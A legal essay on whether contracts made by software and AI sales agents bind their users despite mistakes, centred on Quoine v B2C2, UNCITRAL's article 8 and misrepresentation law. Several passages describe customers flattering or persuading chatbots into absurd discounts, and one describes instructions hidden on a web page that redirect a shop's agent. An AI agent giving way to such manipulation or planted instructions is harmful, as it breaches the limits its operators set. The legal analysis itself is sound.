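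A buyer's questions about whether the shop must honour the deal may be more revealing. While the friends were ordering printers, the accountant discussed the websites' terms with the lawyer, who told him that a successful order was binding. Rajah concluded that the accountant was worried about what would happen when the seller discovered its error. A court could draw the same inference about a buyer who asks an AI sales agent to confirm that its offer is legally binding, because customers rarely ask this about a price they think is right.

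## Whose knowledge counts when software makes the contract?

The Singapore printer buyers lost because of what they knew when they placed their orders. When two programs trade overnight, nobody knows about the trade until morning, so a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), in which programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The company that ran the exchange cancelled the trades as an obvious mistake. Four of the five judges held that it had no right to cancel them.

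### Ten bitcoin for one ether

Quoine ran an online exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could find someone to deal with. A program called the Quoter collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. These orders accounted for around 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange.

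On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords for security reasons and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. It sent no warning, because somebody had disabled the alert. By 19 April customers had used up most of the existing orders.

B2C2, an English company, was another market maker on the exchange. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading software, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that the program would fail if there were ever no orders to calculate from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. The market rate on 19 April was about 0.04 bitcoin.

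Two other customers, Pulsar Trading Capital and Yu Tomita, were trading with ether they had borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software constantly used the orders on the exchange to estimate what it would cost them to buy back the ether they owed. With so few orders left, the software calculated that they might be unable to repay their loans. It automatically bought ether for them, starting with the cheapest offers and working upwards until it reached B2C2's, at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin.

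The majority counted 13 trades with B2C2, while the trial judge and the dissenting judge counted seven. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Pulsar alone was charged 3,000 bitcoin but had only about 13.5.

At 6.15 the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, because Quoine's terms said a filled order was irreversible.

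### Why the trades stood

Quoine first argued that its own documents gave it a right to cancel. In a risk statement posted on its website in March 2017, it had said that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had uploaded it without telling customers that their terms had changed.

The remaining argument was unilateral mistake. Pulsar and Tomita had overpaid, so the mistake was theirs, and the judges assumed without deciding that Quoine could rely on it. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, writing for the majority, found no mistake about a term of the contract. Quoine's software bought at the best available price and Boonen's asked for 10 bitcoin when it ran out of data, as each was designed to do. Pulsar's error was to assume that the exchange would not break down. Like the error about the unloading date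 in *Statoil*, it concerned the circumstances of the contract. The trial judge, in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), had taken the more generous view that Pulsar was mistaken about the price, which is a term.

The majority then asked what B2C2 would have needed to know if there had been a relevant mistake. Quoine wanted the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange that night, where anyone would have seen the price was absurd. The majority found this "wholly artificial" because the traders had chosen to deal through programs, knowing they would not see a price before it bound them, and had not bargained for a right to review it.

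The majority looked at what the programmer knew. B2C2's software was deterministic, so its instructions and the data it received determined what it did on 19 April. The trial judge had compared it to a kitchen blender, but a person who switches on trading software may not know how it will trade, whereas a cook knows what is in the blender. The judge therefore thought that the knowledge that mattered was that of the person who wrote the instructions.

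The majority's test has three parts:

1. The court looks at what the programmer knew, and at anything that a person running the program learned later.
2. The relevant period runs from the writing of the program until the contract is made.
3. The court asks whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and was acting to take advantage of that.

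Boonen's choice of price therefore received close attention. His fallback price was at first close to infinity, but he later reduced it to about 50 bitcoin and, in June 2016, to 10. Quoine's expert suggested that he lowered it to make a sale more likely, since an exchange might reject a higher price. The expert also found that the program would offer to sell at the fallback price but would not send a matching offer to buy, because that order was too small. Boonen had set no limit on how much bitcoin a sale could bring in.

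Boonen agreed that he had wanted the exchange to accept the order. He said he had replaced a single figure for all currencies with a separate one for each pair, choosing prices that B2C2 "would not regret" if a trade went through. The prices also protected the company against bugs and sudden market movements. He told the court that if somebody had predicted, when he left Goldman Sachs, that he would make tens of millions of dollars and end up in a Singapore courtroom, he would have reconsidered his life choices.

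The trial judge accepted that Boonen had thought a sale at the fallback price unlikely and had not considered in detail how it might come about, though he had known that the exchange might run out of orders and that somebody's error might be one cause. The judge called the choice of price opportunistic but not sinister, and the Singapore Court of Appeal saw no reason to disagree. The court gave little weight to the email Boonen wrote after the trades, which suggested that they had surprised him.

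B2C2 thus won its claim for breach of contract. The price of bitcoin had risen so much that the trial judge thought it would be too harsh to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself, so B2C2 was left with a claim for damages.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance agreed that the traders had made no mistake about a term, so they had no remedy at common law. He would have set the trades aside in equity because they resulted from an equally fundamental mistake. In his view, the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening, and the contract is voidable if that trader could only have concluded that something had gone badly wrong.

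Boonen's email gave the court direct evidence of what an experienced trader thought as soon as he saw the trades. Lord Mance found it curious that the trial judgment did not mention the email. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, so Boonen could quickly see that nothing had happened in the wider market to explain the price.

Lord Mance objected to the programmer test mainly because it ignores the market at the time of the contract. The buyer in *Hartog* knew that "per pound" was a mistake because he knew how people were trading hare skins at the time. Boonen could not know in June 2016 what the market would look like the following April. Under the majority's test, his knowledge would count against B2C2 only if he had believed that every future sale at his price must be a mistake, and he could always answer that extreme market conditions might one day produce such a price. "Computers are outworkers,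 not overlords," Lord Mance wrote, and he did not think traders had submitted to them unconditionally.

He did not think Quoine's carelessness mattered, since a mouse eating a cable could have caused the same failure. He also required no proof that B2C2 had behaved badly before the trades, because he thought it unconscionable enough for B2C2 to keep a windfall that it had recognised at once as the result of an error. Like the judges in *Digilandmall*, he preferred equity partly to protect innocent later buyers. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that this should prevent the reversal.

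The dissent gives the more sensible result on these facts. The majority's argument is stronger when applied to the exchange as a whole, where strangers' programs trade all night and each trade may lead to others. If anyone could reopen a trade because its price looked odd the next morning, traders could rely on very little. That concern carries less weight for sales in a furniture shop.

### Can a programmer know about a future mistake?

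In *Unpicking a Fin(e)tech Mess*, Kelvin Low and Mik criticised the trial judgment before the appeal was decided. They understood why the judge had looked to the programmer's knowledge. A party that leaves everything to software knows nothing when the contract is made, and that should not make it immune from the law of mistake. But they thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know of a future mistake. They also objected that the judge had confused knowledge with motive and, by asking why Boonen chose his price, had turned the law of mistake into a weak form of the law of deceit.

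Low and Mik tested the rule by reversing the roles in *Digilandmall*. The shop that mispriced its printers could show that its human customers knew of the mistake. If a human seller made the same error and a company's software bought the printers, the seller would have to prove what a programmer was thinking months earlier. Low and Mik called this "grossly unfair" and preferred the imaginary meeting approach that the judge had rejected.

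The majority held that a programmer has the required knowledge if he foresees a type of mistake and designs the software to exploit it. Someone who writes a program to hunt for prices with a missing zero would meet that standard, even though he cannot know which shop will leave one out. A programmer also has the required knowledge if he learns of a particular error while the program is running and lets the program continue in order to profit.

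This answers the point about Nostradamus well, but the majority's test still confuses knowledge with motive. In an ordinary case, a buyer who knows the price is a mistake and silently accepts has no contract, whatever his motive. Under the majority's test, it also matters whether the programmer was acting to take advantage of a mistake. A programmer who vaguely foresees that his software may profit from other people's errors, and doesn't think about it further, seems to be safe.

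In *Making Mistakes with Machines*, Dhanoa (2021) thinks the Singapore courts reached the right result but should not have considered only the programmer's knowledge and intentions. Dhanoa would first use the American Restatement to ask whether the party relying on the software had accepted the risk of what happened. This would probably shift attention from Boonen's motives to Quoine's precautions. The trial judge listed seven errors or omissions, most of them technical. For example, Quoine's software did not stop trading when the exchange ran out of orders, and did not check whether customers had the bitcoin it was spending.

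The question is still open in England. The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, published its advice on smart legal contracts on 25 November 2021 (Arya, 2021, *Law Commission's Work on Smart Legal Contracts*). In these contracts, a computer program carries out some or all of the work. The Commission generally found the common law flexible enough to deal with them (Castle, 2022, *Smart contracts practical tips from the law commissions advice to government*), but it had a reservation about unilateral mistake where computers agree a contract autonomously. Norton Rose Fulbright quotes the Commission's recommendation that courts clarify whose knowledge matters, over what period, and what type of knowledge is required.

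*Quoine* answers each of these questions, but English courts do not have to follow it. The law firm Burges Salmon expects courts to consider the programmer's knowledge if the algorithm is deterministic. It also notes that legislation may become necessary as the technology develops.

### A person at the keyboard

In the incidents with chatbots, the buyer was a person and only the seller used software. If the seller claims to have made a mistake, the court does not need the programmer test, because it can ask what the buyer knew when he agreed. Lord Mance's test usually gives the same result, because the buyer has read the whole conversation and does not need to imagine the circumstances. If a shop's agent offers him a £600 desk for £6, he will struggle to enforce the sale under either test. If the agent comes down to £540 after polite haggling, he has no reason to suspect a mistake under either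 test.

The programmer test also matters when the customer makes the mistake. Suppose a woman tells a shop's AI sales agent that she is furnishing an office for ten people, then types 100 chairs when she means 10. The agent takes the order. Under the majority's test, if it applies to such an agent at all, she would have to show that somebody had set up the agent to exploit errors like hers, which is very unlikely. Lord Mance would ask what a reasonable shopkeeper would have thought on reading the chat.

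His approach is more attractive here than it was in *Quoine*. B2C2's program received only prices and quantities, whereas the agent received a sentence about ten people. A shop can instruct a language model to question orders that don't fit what the customer has said. It seems odd for a shop to benefit from leaving orders to software without giving that instruction. The same difficulty arises on the buyer's side when the buyer also uses an AI agent.

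### Was the seller wrong about the price or about its agent?

A seller who can prove what the buyer knew must still show the right kind of mistake, and *Quoine* could make that difficult for the owner of an AI sales agent. If he was asleep when the agent sold a £600 desk for £60, he had no belief about that sale, only a general belief that his agent would behave sensibly. A buyer could argue that this is like Pulsar's belief that the exchange would not break down. If a court agrees, the buyer keeps the desk under the common law rule, even if he knew the owner would be horrified.

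In *I, Contract*, Giancaspro (2022) reaches much the same conclusion about contracts run by AI. He distinguishes a malfunction, in which a coding fault makes a program depart from its instructions, from a decision that falls within its instructions but that no sensible person would have made. One of his examples is a coffee machine instructed to order only as much coffee as necessary. It orders twice the usual amount because it predicts that the holidays will be stressful. The owner knew that the machine could make such decisions. In Giancaspro's view, the owner was mistaken about how the machine would carry out its instructions, not about the terms of the contract. The owner's claim of mistake would probably fail under the American Restatement as well, because he used the machine knowing that he could not predict everything it would do.

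This is a strong argument against a seller who gives an agent wide discretion. Anthropic's Claudius had been put in charge of a business when it made the poor decision to give away a tungsten cube.

The argument is weaker when the seller has decided on a price or a limit. Giancaspro is writing about smart contracts that apply their own terms after the parties have agreed to them. If a driver and an insurer agree that a program will set the premium each month, a surprising premium may be what they bargained for. But a customer in a furniture shop has agreed to nothing before the agent names its price, and that price is a term of the contract. A seller also does not intend an error merely because he knows that errors happen. Shopkeepers know that staff sometimes mistype prices, yet a mistyped price is the standard example of a mistake about a term.

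*Quoine* leaves room for this distinction. Both sides accepted that the programs had worked as intended. An instruction to buy at the best available price covers any price, including 10 bitcoin, whereas selling a desk for £60 would breach an instruction never to sell it for less than £500. In discussing Quoine's risk statement, the majority said it would be unsurprising if an exchange could cancel a trade whose value the user had not intended. The judges were interpreting a clause, not stating the law of mistake, but a seller could usefully cite the comparison.

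In defining the mistake, the trial judge asked whether a party was mistaken about the terms on which the computer "was programmed to form" a contract, and accepted that the party might have made this mistake long before the sale. A shop owner who has set a £500 minimum and believes his agent applies it seems to meet that description, even if he is asleep when the agent sells the desk.

The mistake is easiest to classify when the agent misquotes a price list, because it is then a mistake about a term, much as it was for the German laptop seller. An agent that ignores a minimum price in its instructions has probably caused the same kind of mistake. The buyer could reply that the owner took a risk by putting the minimum in the instructions when he could have put it in code. That criticism is reasonable, but it concerns who should bear the risk and does not show that the owner meant to sell for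 £60.

The British shop is harder to classify. Its owner had never meant the chatbot to make financial decisions, so he could say that he intended to sell only at his listed prices. His argument would be much stronger if he could produce an instruction telling the chatbot this. Without one, the customer could say that the owner failed to think about what the chatbot might do.

The answer matters less in some countries than in others. The American rule covers mistakes about a basic assumption, which need not concern a term, although the seller may still bear the risk. The Singapore Court of Appeal left open whether equity can help a party whose fundamental mistake is not about a term, though Lord Mance thought it could. In England, *Statoil* rules out such relief unless a higher court disagrees, so an English seller has the most to lose if a judge decides that his mistake was only about his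 agent.

### When nobody can predict the output

The majority tied the programmer test to deterministic software, which it described as always producing the same output from the same input and doing only what somebody programmed it to do. B2C2's software had both properties, but software can have one without the other. A developer can turn off most of the randomness in a language model's choice of words, so that the same conversation nearly always gets the same reply. But nobody chose that reply, and the only practical way to find out what it will be is to run the model. Conversely, a program that picks a discount at random between 5% and 15% is non-deterministic, but its programmer knows everything it might do. A test based on knowledge should therefore depend more on whether somebody could foresee the output than on whether the software would repeat it.

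Dhanoa illustrates how older software goes wrong with a story about a programmer whose spouse asks for a loaf of bread and adds, "If they have eggs, pick up a dozen." The programmer comes home with thirteen loaves. A careful reader can find this kind of error in the instructions. A language model would almost certainly have bought the eggs, but a persistent stallholder might talk it into paying £50 for them, and nobody could find that error by reading its instructions.

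The programmer of an AI sales agent is hard to identify. OpenAI, Fullpath and the dealer all had a part in the Chevrolet chatbot, but none of them decided to sell a Tahoe for $1. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but deliberately did not say how.

A court could keep the majority's test and apply it to the business that uses the agent. It would ask what kinds of mistake the managers expected customers to make, and whether the managers set out to profit from them. Since later knowledge counts, a shop that learned from its chat logs that the agent was accepting obvious typing errors could not safely let it continue for the extra sales. But a shop that never read its logs would escape, unless the court decided that it had deliberately ignored the obvious.

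A court could instead look for knowledge in what the model wrote. Some agents write working notes before they reply. If an agent wrote in its notes on the order for 100 chairs that the customer probably meant 10, a judge might treat the shop as if an employee had written that. This would catch some bad cases, but it would give shops a reason to use agents that keep no notes. The notes also may not accurately reflect why the model replied as it did.

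Lord Mance's test avoids these problems because it does not depend on how the software works. The court asks whether a reasonable person reading the conversation would have seen a fundamental mistake. The loss of certainty that worried the majority is also smaller in a shop, where there is a record of what both sides wrote and the seller can often reverse the sale before anyone else is affected. This seems the better rule for language models, but it is the view of one dissenting judge.

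Unpredictable output also makes it harder to prove what went wrong. Quoine's expert could enter the fallback prices into B2C2's trading strategy and see which orders came out. With a language model, repeating the conversation once proves little. The seller would need the original chat log, the agent's instructions at the time, and the results of many repeated tests. If the agent keeps to its minimum price in 999 tests out of 1,000, the sale of the desk for £60 looks like an error, but if it goes below the minimum in one test out of five, the buyer can argue that such sales are part of the agent's normal behaviour.

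## What do statutes on automated contracting say about unexpected outputs?

The judges in *Quoine* had to adapt the law of mistake to software, whereas a legislature can write rules specifically for it. Several have done so for customers who press the wrong key, but these older rules give very little help to a seller whose software makes the error. The Model Law contains an optional article that could help the seller, though no country appears to have enacted it.

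### When the customer makes the error

Section 10 of UETA protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent. He can escape the effect of the erroneous message if:

1. the electronic agent gave him no opportunity to prevent or correct the error;
2. on learning of the error, he promptly tells the other side about it and explains that he did not intend to be bound;
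3. he takes reasonable steps to return what he received, or to destroy it if the other side asks him to; and
4. he has not used it or had any benefit from it.

The woman who typed 100 chairs when she meant 10 would have a good claim if the shop's agent placed the order immediately. If the agent first asked her to confirm an order for 100 chairs, and she said yes without reading the message, she has no claim under this section because she had an opportunity to correct the error. The parties cannot exclude this protection by agreement, so the simplest way for a seller to avoid these claims is to ask customers to confirm their orders.

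Another part of section 10 can also help a business. If the parties agreed to use a security procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that party can avoid the effect of a garbled message that the other would have caught by following it too. But this applies only to messages that change or go wrong in transmission, and the British customer received exactly what the chatbot wrote. For all other errors, UETA defers to the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

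Article 14 of the Electronic Communications Convention similarly lets a natural person withdraw the part of a message that contains an input error, if he sent the message to another party's automated system and the system gave him no chance to correct the error. He must notify the other party as soon as possible after learning of the error, and must not have used the goods or services or received any material benefit from them. A company has the same right if its employee made the error.

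The right to withdraw part of a message can save the rest of an order. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *The Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade and Guide to Enactment* (2025), a template for statutes in Commonwealth countries, points out that correcting a mistaken entry need not cancel the whole transaction. A buyer who mistypes the number of chairs could still get the lamps he ordered with them. Because the Convention excludes consumer purchases, article 14 mainly helps people like an office manager who orders too many machine parts from a foreign supplier.

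The European Union's E-Commerce Directive (2000) requires sellers to give customers effective and accessible technical means of finding and correcting input errors before they order, although two businesses may agree otherwise. The duty does not apply to contracts made entirely by email or equivalent individual communications. A seller whose AI agent makes sales in a chat might claim this exemption, but the argument looks weak if no employee reads the customer's messages.

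These rules are all based on the assumption that the seller designed the machine and that the customer can't reason with it. They don't help a shop owner whose agent has promised a customer 80% off, because the customer typed what he meant to type.

### UCITA

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), an American model statute from 1999, came closer to protecting the party using the automated system. Only Virginia and Maryland adopted it. It covers transactions in computer information, such as software licences and access to databases, so it would not apply to sales of a desk or a Tahoe.

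Under section 206, two electronic agents can form a contract if their actions indicate acceptance of an offer, but a court may grant appropriate relief if those actions resulted from fraud, electronic mistake or something similar. This rule is generous to anyone whose software has gone wrong, because it has no express requirement about what the other side knew. Under a rule like this, Pulsar could have asked for relief from the trades in *Quoine* without proving what Boonen was thinking when he chose his fallback price.

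Section 206 provides this relief only where both sides use electronic agents. A person dealing with an electronic agent makes a contract by doing something he has reason to know will cause the agent to perform or will indicate acceptance. The contract excludes any term he added if he had reason to know that the agent could not react to it. For example, if a customer buying software types "I will pay half" into the delivery notes box and then clicks the buy button, he has bought the software at full price.

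The British customer did something similar when he typed the rejected discount code into the comments box. Under a rule like section 206, the discount would probably not have been part of his order, and he might have owed the full price. That would be harsh, since the owner could see from the comment what the customer expected to pay.

The rule would help a seller much less with what happened in the chat itself, because it was written for machines that ignore input they were not built to process. A language model can react to almost any term a customer proposes, and the seller usually complains that the model agreed to the term.

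### Article 8 of the Model Law

Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that UNCITRAL's earlier instruments fall short in dealing with the autonomy of AI. The Model Law's main provision on the subject is article 8, on unexpected actions. Suppose an automated system acts, and article 7 attributes the action to the seller. Under article 8, the buyer is not entitled to rely on that action if, in all the circumstances:

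1. the seller could not reasonably have expected the action; and
2. the buyer knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the seller did not expect it.

The article protects buyers in the same way when their own systems surprise them, and the parties can agree on a different rule.

Article 8 is in square brackets, which means a country can enact the rest of the Model Law without it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, the prevailing view during drafting was that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs, and that a separate rule might do harm by interfering with national contract law and established trade practices. The article stayed in as an option because some countries might find it a useful supplement.

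The guide starts from the principle that a business bears the risk of what its automated system does. Article 8 makes an exception where it would be unfair to let the other side benefit. A seller therefore cannot escape a bargain just by proving that his agent behaved strangely. He must also show what the buyer knew or should have known.

The exception covers unexpected outputs from a system that worked as designed, as well as those caused by a programming error, a transmission error or interference by a third party. For example, a rival might hide instructions on a supplier's web page, and a shop's agent might read them and start selling everything at a tenth of the price. The shop could probably show that it had not expected this, but it would still have to honour the sales to customers who reasonably took the prices for a clearance. A buyer who manipulates the agent himself is not a third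 party, but the exception can still apply to his purchase because it also covers systems that worked as designed.

The condition about the seller is objective, so a court considers what he could reasonably have expected at the time of the action, not what he actually expected. The condition about the buyer is easier to satisfy, because either what he knew or what he ought to have known is enough. Giacomelli thought he was texting a person at the BMW dealership, so he had little reason to suspect that the offer would surprise the dealership.

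If both conditions hold, the seller can use article 8 to deny that a contract exists or that it contains a particular term. He can also rely on any other defence he has, because the article's second paragraph preserves other rules of law, including the law of mistake, and the parties' own arrangements, such as a trading platform's rules for reversing erroneous trades. The article does not allocate the burden of proof. National law would probably place it on the party trying to escape the bargain.

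UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same contract law to deals made on paper, by email or through software. According to its guide, article 8 departs from this policy. If a human clerk grants a foolish discount, the shop has to rely on the limits of the clerk's authority or on the law of mistake. A shop that replaced the clerk with an AI agent would gain an extra defence under article 8.

### An 80% discount under article 8

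Suppose the British shop had been in a country where article 8 was in force, and the customer's order had otherwise created a contract. Article 7 would attribute the discount to the shop, and neither retelling mentions an agreement that would displace article 8. The owner would then have to satisfy both conditions.

He has a good argument that he could not reasonably have expected to sell at 80% off. Under the guide, courts should consider the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and any past practice between the parties. Shops rarely take 80% off a large order because a customer asks, and this chatbot had worked for six months without trouble.

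The guide also reports a suggestion, made during drafting, that an action is "unexpected" if the party, had it known of the action from the outset, would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. The British owner would certainly have refused. But this test also covers unwanted deals that a seller could have foreseen. A court should still consider what the owner could have expected when he let a chatbot register orders and left it alone overnight.

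The customer would struggle to show he had no reason to know the discount would surprise the owner, because he had spent an hour getting it and the checkout refused the code. Article 8 concerns what he should have known about the owner's expectations, not whether he sincerely believed the law would hold the shop to its chatbot's promise.

He would have a better case if he had stopped at the chatbot's first offer of 25%. Many shops give discounts of that size, so a customer who gets one after some haggling need not suspect that anything has gone wrong. The owner had never meant the chatbot to make financial decisions, but the customer may not have known that.

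Article 8 does not specify what happens to the rest of the deal. If a court removed only the discount, the customer would have to pay a full price he never agreed to. It seems fairer in that case to recognise no contract at all. In other cases, a court could sensibly remove a single term, such as a promise of free repairs for life that the agent added to a sale at the normal price. The Commonwealth Secretariat likewise accepts that an unexpected action need not undo the whole contract, and that its effect depends on the context.

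### When everyone knows that chatbots give way

The condition about the seller's expectations is becoming harder for sellers to meet. In December 2023 a car dealer could plausibly claim that it had not expected a customer to get its chatbot to agree to sell a Tahoe for $1. Since then, journalists have reported several such incidents, and Anthropic has described how customers persuaded its AI shopkeeper to give away stock. A seller who installs an AI agent now has good reason to expect that somebody will try to persuade it to accept an absurd price and may succeed.

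The better known this kind of manipulation becomes, the harder it is for sellers to use article 8. A seller can more easily argue that a buyer who has read about the trick knew the seller did not want the deal, but this helps only with the condition about the buyer, and the seller has to satisfy both conditions.

Much depends on how specifically a court defines the action. Suppose a shop's agent has 1,000 conversations a week and, on average, sells below its minimum price in one of them. The shop should expect about one such sale a week, although it cannot predict which customer will get it. According to the guide, the court should consider the particular action at the time it occurred, which favours the shop. Taken to an extreme, this reading would make almost every language model output unexpected, and a business would no longer bear the risk of its own system.

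A more workable approach would be to ask whether a seller who had taken sensible precautions would still have been surprised. The guide supports this to some extent, since it treats the seller's information about the system's design and operation as potentially relevant, though it recognises that he might not have understood it. A vendor's clear warning that customers can argue its chatbot into giving discounts would therefore count against a shop that ignored it. Refusing to test the agent would do little to help the shop, because the court considers what the shop could reasonably have expected. A seller who had capped discounts at 10% in the checkout software would be in a stronger position if the agent got around the cap by giving out store credit.

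It may not matter much if article 8 becomes less useful over time. The Commonwealth Secretariat thinks such a rule may be particularly helpful while many businesses are still adapting to AI-driven contracting, although it expects questions of fairness to continue after that. Sellers can also fall back on the law of mistake, since *Hartog* does not require an English seller to show that his error was unforeseeable.

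### Article 8 and the tests in *Quoine*

Article 8 would help an English seller most if a court treated his mistake as one about his agent rather than about a term of the contract. He would not have to prove any particular kind of mistake, only that he could not reasonably have expected the sale and that the buyer should have known this.

When the buyer is a person, article 8's condition about his knowledge resembles Lord Mance's test, since both depend on what a reasonable person would have realised. But article 8 could be harder on careless sellers, because a seller who ignores an obvious risk may be unable to show that he could not have expected the result. Lord Mance did not think Quoine's carelessness mattered. Article 8 is easier to satisfy in another respect, because its text does not require the mistake to be fundamental.

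The majority's programmer test protects the party who wants to keep the bargain more than article 8 does. Under that test, he loses only if the programmer was acting to take advantage of a mistake. Article 8 does not require any particular motive, so a buyer who simply accepts a price that he should know is unintended cannot rely on that price.

The comparison is harder when two programs trade with each other. Pulsar could have argued that nobody expects to pay 250 times the market rate, but it would also have had to show that B2C2 should have known this. The guide refers to a reasonable person in the same situation. The result depends on whether that person is a trader who left his software running overnight, and so had no way of knowing about the trades, or one who saw them as they happened and would have recognised the problem at once. The Singapore judges disagreed about much the same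 question, which article 8 does not resolve.

UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining what the user of an automated system intends or knows. One suggestion was to infer this from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, which is close to the programmer test. UNCITRAL left the question to judges because national laws and the possible situations vary so much.

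### Enactment

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law, with or without article 8, but the evidence is incomplete. UNCITRAL's (2026) overview of its treaties and model laws, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for the Model Law on Automated Contracting. The latest model law whose enactments it lists is from 2022. Countries do not have to notify the UN when they enact a model law, as the consultancy Galexia notes, so a new statute could go unnoticed.

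In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time because legislators have other priorities. The paper is a draft of terms that businesses could use in the meantime. It also warns that there is no common understanding of what counts as an unexpected outcome. In July 2026 UNCITRAL decided to do further work on automated contracting, which also suggests that legislation is some way off.

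UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, has been far more influential. More than 100 jurisdictions have adopted it, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Canada has adopted a version of it but none of UNCITRAL's later model laws, so the BMW dealership in Toronto could not have relied on article 8.

The Commonwealth adopted its template in September 2025, which may encourage its members to use the Model Law. The template includes an optional version of article 8 that favours sellers slightly more. Under the Model Law, a buyer might argue that he thought this particular shop had come to expect absurd discounts. That argument would not help him under the Commonwealth version if he should have known that the shop could not reasonably have expected one.

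The template does not bind Commonwealth members. In May 2026 Mauritius, a member, passed *The Electronic Transactions (Amendment) Act 2026*, which takes effect on dates the government must set by proclamation. The Act recognises contracts that automated systems make without human review. It also gives people a right to withdraw input errors, closely following article 14 of the Convention. It contains nothing like article 8, so a Mauritian shop whose agent gave away an 80% discount would have to look for a defence in the general law.

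## Does it matter that the buyer manipulated the AI?

A shop that cannot use a rule like article 8 has to rely on the general law. The law of mistake depends mainly on what the buyer knew. Other rules depend on how he got his price, so a customer may keep a discount he asked for but loses the same discount if he lied to get it.

Under English law, people negotiating a contract owe each other no general duty to bargain in good faith. In *Walford v Miles* (1992) the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, held that they may pursue their own interests as long as they make no misrepresentations.

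### Asking and persuading

A customer may ask for any price he likes, so if an AI sales agent agrees to take 10% off, the seller cannot complain about the customer's conduct. The seller would have to prove a mistake, and in England he must also prove that the customer knew or ought to have known of it. He will nearly always fail to prove this for a 10% discount. He has a good chance if the AI sold a car for $1, but only because the customer's knowledge can be inferred from so low a price.

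Asking a chatbot for a better price forty times is also lawful. Two doctrines deal with pressure, and neither fits a stubborn customer very well. Duress requires an illegitimate threat that leaves the other party with no reasonable alternative to agreeing. A customer may legitimately threaten to shop elsewhere, and the shop can still refuse the deal. Undue influence is the abuse of a relationship of trust or dependence, as when a carer gets an elderly patient to sign over a house. A shop doesn't depend on its customers in this way, even if flattery can sway its chatbot.

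Persistence therefore matters mainly as evidence of what the customer knew. Neither retelling of the British case mentions a lie, and praising the AI was not itself a wrong. If the shop's owner had to defend a claim, his best argument would be that the customer knew an 80% discount was unintended. The hour of praise and arithmetic would help to prove it.

### Bluffs and lies

A misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads somebody to make a contract. The victim can set the contract aside, and can also claim damages for deceit if the lie was deliberate. A seller who wants to set a sale aside for misrepresentation must prove that:

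1. the customer stated a fact, expressly or by implication;
2. the statement was false; and
3. it played a real part in the agent's decision to agree.

For deceit he must also prove that the customer knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

Misrepresentation can be easier to prove than mistake, because the price doesn't have to look wrong. Suppose a customer tells a shop's agent that a competitor sells the shop's £600 desk for £510, and the agent matches that price. If no competitor does, the shop can undo the sale, even though £510 is an unremarkable price for the desk. The same applies to a customer who falsely claims to be a nurse to get a nurses' discount, or who invents a promise from the manager.

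In England, a buyer who lies to a shop cannot normally defend himself by saying that the shop should have checked. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor agreed to buy a house along with a share in a practice after the seller had exaggerated the practice's income. The seller had offered him papers that would have revealed the truth. The Court of Appeal let the solicitor out of the contract even though he had not studied them. There seems no reason to apply a different rule when the buyer lies to the shop's chatbot instead of a person.

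Bluffs are harder to classify. "I can't go above £500" is often untrue, and English law treats a person's state of mind as a fact that he can misstate. But experienced hagglers don't take such remarks literally. Under the commentary to the American Bar Association's conduct rules for lawyers, a negotiator's estimate of value, or statement of what settlement a party would accept, is ordinarily not a statement of material fact. A court would probably be just as tolerant of a customer who understated his budget, but less so if he invented a rival offer with a name and a figure, because the agent could treat that as information about the market.

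Language models may also respond to stories that would not sway a shopkeeper, such as an invented hardship. The seller then has to show that the story caused the discount. Unlike the employer of a human clerk, he can test this by running the conversation many times with the story and many times without it. If the agent gives the discount about equally often either way, the story probably did not cause it.

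### Lying to a machine

The buyer can reply that he deceived nobody. Deceiving someone means making them believe something false, and if the AI agent made the sale without staff involved, nobody at the shop had read the lie. Most of the law on this point comes from criminal cases and statutes, because people were cheating cash machines and card terminals long before AI sellers existed.

Under section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to make a gain or cause a loss. They must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading, but nobody has to believe it. cwaudit's *Summary Of The Fraud Act*, written for the health service, gives the example of someone paying with a credit card they have no right to use, where it makes no difference whether the merchant is deceived.

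Section 2(5) treats a statement as made once somebody submits it, in any form, to equipment or software designed to handle communications, whether or not a person is involved. The Law Commission had thought such a rule unnecessary, but the government included it because distinguishing a lie to software from a lie to a person seemed artificial. The rule plainly covers an AI sales agent, so a customer who dishonestly invents a competitor's price to get a discount may be committing a crime.

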